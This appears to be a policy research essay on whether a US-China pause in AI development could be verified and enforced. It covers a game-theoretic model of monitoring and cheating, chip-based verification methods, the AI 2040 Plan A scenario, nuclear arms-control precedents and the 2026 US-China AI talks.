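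Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both slowed down. Monitoring can change this if it detects cheating while the other country still has time to restart. The cheating country then gets 1 instead of 3.2. If the chance of being caught in time is *q*, cheating has an average payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*q*, so keeping the agreement is better once *q* reaches about 32 percent.

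That chance depends on how good the monitoring is and how long the other country has to respond. Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a breakout, in findings a month, and *w* the response time in months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when *m* times *w* is 0.383. So:

monitoring needed = 0.383 / response time

Better monitoring costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27 times *m*, and each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Each will therefore accept an *m* of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, which would uncover a breakout after 18 months on average. If the response time is shorter than 6.89 months, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

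A 32 percent chance of getting caught is enough to deter a government that weighs average payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. To reduce that to one time in ten, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring, even with a full year to respond, and each would pay more than three times what it gained from the agreement. Governments that want this much assurance would therefore need far cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example.

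### Why the response time shrinks

At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to discover a breakout and restart before the follower catches up. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that breaks out later has more compute and reaches the leader's level sooner, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Response time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
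|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so after 18.9 months both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement can then collapse even if neither has cheated. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the first day. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breakout, the agreement lasts only to month 10.9.

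The two countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check. Gan calculates that this would cut the risk under cooperation by about a third. Cooperation would then be more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement would last until month 25.5.

The agreement may end sooner than these dates suggest, because the follower probably copies less than Gan assumes. If only a little over half of the follower's progress comes from copying, the agreement would last about six months by Gan's figures. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, the agreement couldn't begin without cheaper monitoring. Chip controls could therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, even though they make China less willing to negotiate one.

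One of Gan's other assumptions may make cooperation look harder than it is, and another may make it look easier. The game treats being overtaken during the pause as a defeat, but in the same scenario the leader still finishes first after it restarts. If only finishing first mattered, a follower would have little reason to cheat. The game also assumes that the leader would restart if it caught its rival cheating, but a leader that believed a race carried an 80 percent risk of catastrophe might prefer to stay paused. When the scenario's own risks replace the lower ones in the game, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

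Gan assumes that compute will keep growing, but negotiators could agree to restrict that growth. If both countries stopped adding AI chips, or added them only where inspectors could see them, the response time would shrink much more slowly. This would be a bigger sacrifice for AI companies than a pause in research, since they also need new chips to serve their customers.

### What inspectors could check

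Chips are the easiest thing to verify because a few factories make them, they work best in large data centres, and they use a lot of electricity. Ideas are harder to verify because they have none of these properties. The table compares the main methods, and the last column gives rough judgements.

| Method | How ready it is | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at factories and data centres | Inspections could start as soon as governments allowed them | Smuggled chips and secret sites |
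| Chips that report their own location | Needs new technology and protection against tampering | Older chips without the feature |
| Equipment that monitors what a data centre is doing | Perhaps one or two years away | Work on chips outside the monitored sites |
| Checking the records of training runs | Unproven against a government that wants to deceive | Runs that nobody recorded |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspections and chips that report their location. Inspections need no new technology but require access to buildings that companies and governments guard closely. A first count of China's chips would also have to include smuggled ones, which their owners have reason to hide.

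Checking training runs shows what a country is doing, while counting chips shows only what it could do. Because nobody can measure danger directly, the same paper uses the compute in a model's main training run as a substitute. A limit on that compute would have to keep falling. If better methods continue to halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, matching a model just over the limit today would take only an eighth as much compute in two years.

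Some promises may be almost impossible to check. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because armies don't want rivals examining their drones. Harack also thinks research now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less threatening to the countries inspected.

### Plan A

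*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a story about how a full agreement might work, based on what its authors think governments should do. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI improve slowly until it matches top human experts in 2035, and then pause until 2040. Without an agreement, the authors expect superintelligence in 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

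Each country declares its chips and then moves nearly all of them to licensed data centres. Auditors from the other country make sure that these sites have working monitoring equipment. More auditors at the chip factories check that new chips go to the same sites. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could then be confident that it had accounted for at least 98.5 percent of China's chips.

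Under Gan's square-root rule, a secret project with the remaining 1.5 percent of a country's chips would do research at only about 12 percent of the speed it could reach with all of them. In the earlier numerical example, slowing the follower's own research this much lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 26, even if it copies as quickly as before. Gan's game assumes that a cheat can secretly use its entire research programme, but Plan A's audits would prevent that. A country could still expel the inspectors and use every chip it had, though its rival would know at once.

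But 26 months is less than half of a five-year pause. When Gan extended the model to a six-year pause and slower AI development, cooperation still lasted only to month 19.1, or month 27.8 with equal safety research. For cooperation to last through the pause, Plan A would have to make monitoring much cheaper or limit secret computing as well as it promises. *additional research for plan a*, the plan's list of open questions, says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

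Plan A also relies on "total research transparency", in which each country lets the other see all its AI research, according to *total research transparency would be nice*. Rules on large data centres would not stop researchers from discovering and publishing a method efficient enough to build dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, and counting chips would not protect anyone if that happened.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a political objection. In one scene, the two countries see each other's research first, and then their leaders bargain and threaten until they agree on what to ban. The weaker country would therefore give up its secrets without knowing which rules it would get in return. Governments usually want to settle a treaty's rules before they let inspectors in.

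### What nuclear agreements managed

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed over whether international controls or American disarmament should come first. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs after the controls were working.

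Moscow wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. It also disliked the inspections and the loss of its veto, and it was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. To the Soviets, Baruch was asking the follower to stop before the leader gave up its advantage.

A joint pause in AI has the same problem, because it would keep the United States in first place. Gan's game mostly avoids this by assuming the two countries have equal shares of control. If the leader expected 55 percent of control instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would last less than three months. China might therefore demand something in return for accepting second place, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of American AI.

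Later agreements were less ambitious and more successful. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers. Each side used satellites to check on the other and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The START treaty of 1991 added on-site inspections. Missiles were large enough to count, and each side had so many that a few hidden ones would have made little difference. A hidden AI project might matter much more, particularly if it produced systems that could speed up their own development.

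Nuclear inspections also depended on political relations. Inspections under New START, a successor treaty signed in 2010, stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads each, so losing inspections left neither defenceless. If AI inspections stopped during a pause, each government might have only months to decide whether its rival was cheating.

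### When inspection teaches the follower

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is keeping its promises, but what they see can also help a rival defeat it. Gan's game leaves out this risk and counts only the resources that monitoring uses.

Inspections can expose secrets, a problem that nuclear inspectors partly avoided. Under START, the host country could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The details of an AI training run are harder to shield from inspectors. Records detailed enough to prove that a company isn't building a stronger model might also show how it built its last one. Disclosing the location of every chip would also give a rival a list of targets for sabotage.

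Inspections can weaken the agreement they are meant to enforce, because the follower has more to learn from such records than the leader does. In the earlier example, diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap each month, and the follower catches up in 12 months. If inspections raised that rate to 20 percent, the follower would catch up in less than ten months. If they raised it to 50 percent, the follower would catch up in five and a half months, which is less than the 6.89 months required in Gan's example.

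If an agreement to pause required total research transparency, Chinese laboratories would learn American methods. They couldn't use them openly during the pause, but they would still have them if the agreement broke down. A government that mainly feared a catastrophe might accept this, but one that mainly wanted to keep its lead would not. Monitoring equipment that reported only whether a data centre was training a model, without copying the data, would leak less but would also do less to reassure a suspicious rival.

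Sharing safety research creates a similar conflict, but it can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that both countries eventually finish building their most powerful AI and neither can end the danger from the other's. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone would leave a 94 percent chance of catastrophe. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance would fall to 47 percent.

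Some safety knowledge helps people build more capable models, though Gan assumes that none does. For example, researchers concerned about safety helped develop the technique of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which also made the models much better products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

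Nobody has agreed on how to separate safe knowledge from sensitive knowledge. The table gives one rough way to do it.

| What a country might share | How it helps safety | How much it helps a rival's models |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of accidents, without technical details of the model | Warns others about the same faults | Very little |
| Rules for who can stop a training run, and when | Makes it easier to act on a warning | Very little |
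| Tests for dangerous behaviour | Lets both countries look for the same signs | A little, or more if a rival trains on the tests |
| Ways to protect model weights | Keeps models away from criminals | Very little, but they make the rival harder to spy on |
| Tools for examining a model's internal workings | Might expose hidden aims | Some, since they can also show how to improve it |
| Methods that make models follow instructions | Makes models easier to control | A lot |
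| Methods for checking AI's work on long tasks | Catches errors that people would miss | A lot, because the checks can guide training |
| Full records of a model's reasoning | Shows how failures happen | A lot, because a rival can distil them |

Even rivals could share the first two kinds now, along with the results of many tests. Methods that improve both safety and capability are harder to share. The leader might share them only if it thought a reckless follower was more dangerous than a stronger one. Agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research avoids part of this choice, since each country can do its own work and inspectors need to check only how much it does.

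### The talks of 2026

Chinese and American experts have discussed AI for years without committing their governments to anything. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy says it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings since October 2019, and that the two have published three reports on terminology. The work on terminology is useful because two governments can't limit something they define differently.

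The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations for the summit that followed were low. On September 24 President Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

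The two leaders nevertheless agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their governments described the deal in similar terms, except for the name of the technology. The White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry still called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

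Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone can build. The White House didn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was one likely trigger. He said the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, which is a smaller version of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

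On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries can share this kind of safety knowledge without giving up much. Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working, VOA noted in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

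Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, a change from his position in September. Bessent said they had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

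The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called on the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's official record of the meeting adds little, as jacquesthibs notes. The understanding about military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, since an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

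It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate meeting. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but the published accounts of their summit describe no formal session between officials. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised dialogue.

The competition continued outside the meeting. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier. *Trump Warns* (RealClearPolitics, 2026) reports that on December 4 Trump said superintelligence "might be too super" and called for some care, but also promised to keep the American lead.

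Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the two sides could agree to. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. A modest agreement there on which incidents to report and who would answer the call would at least make the channel usable.
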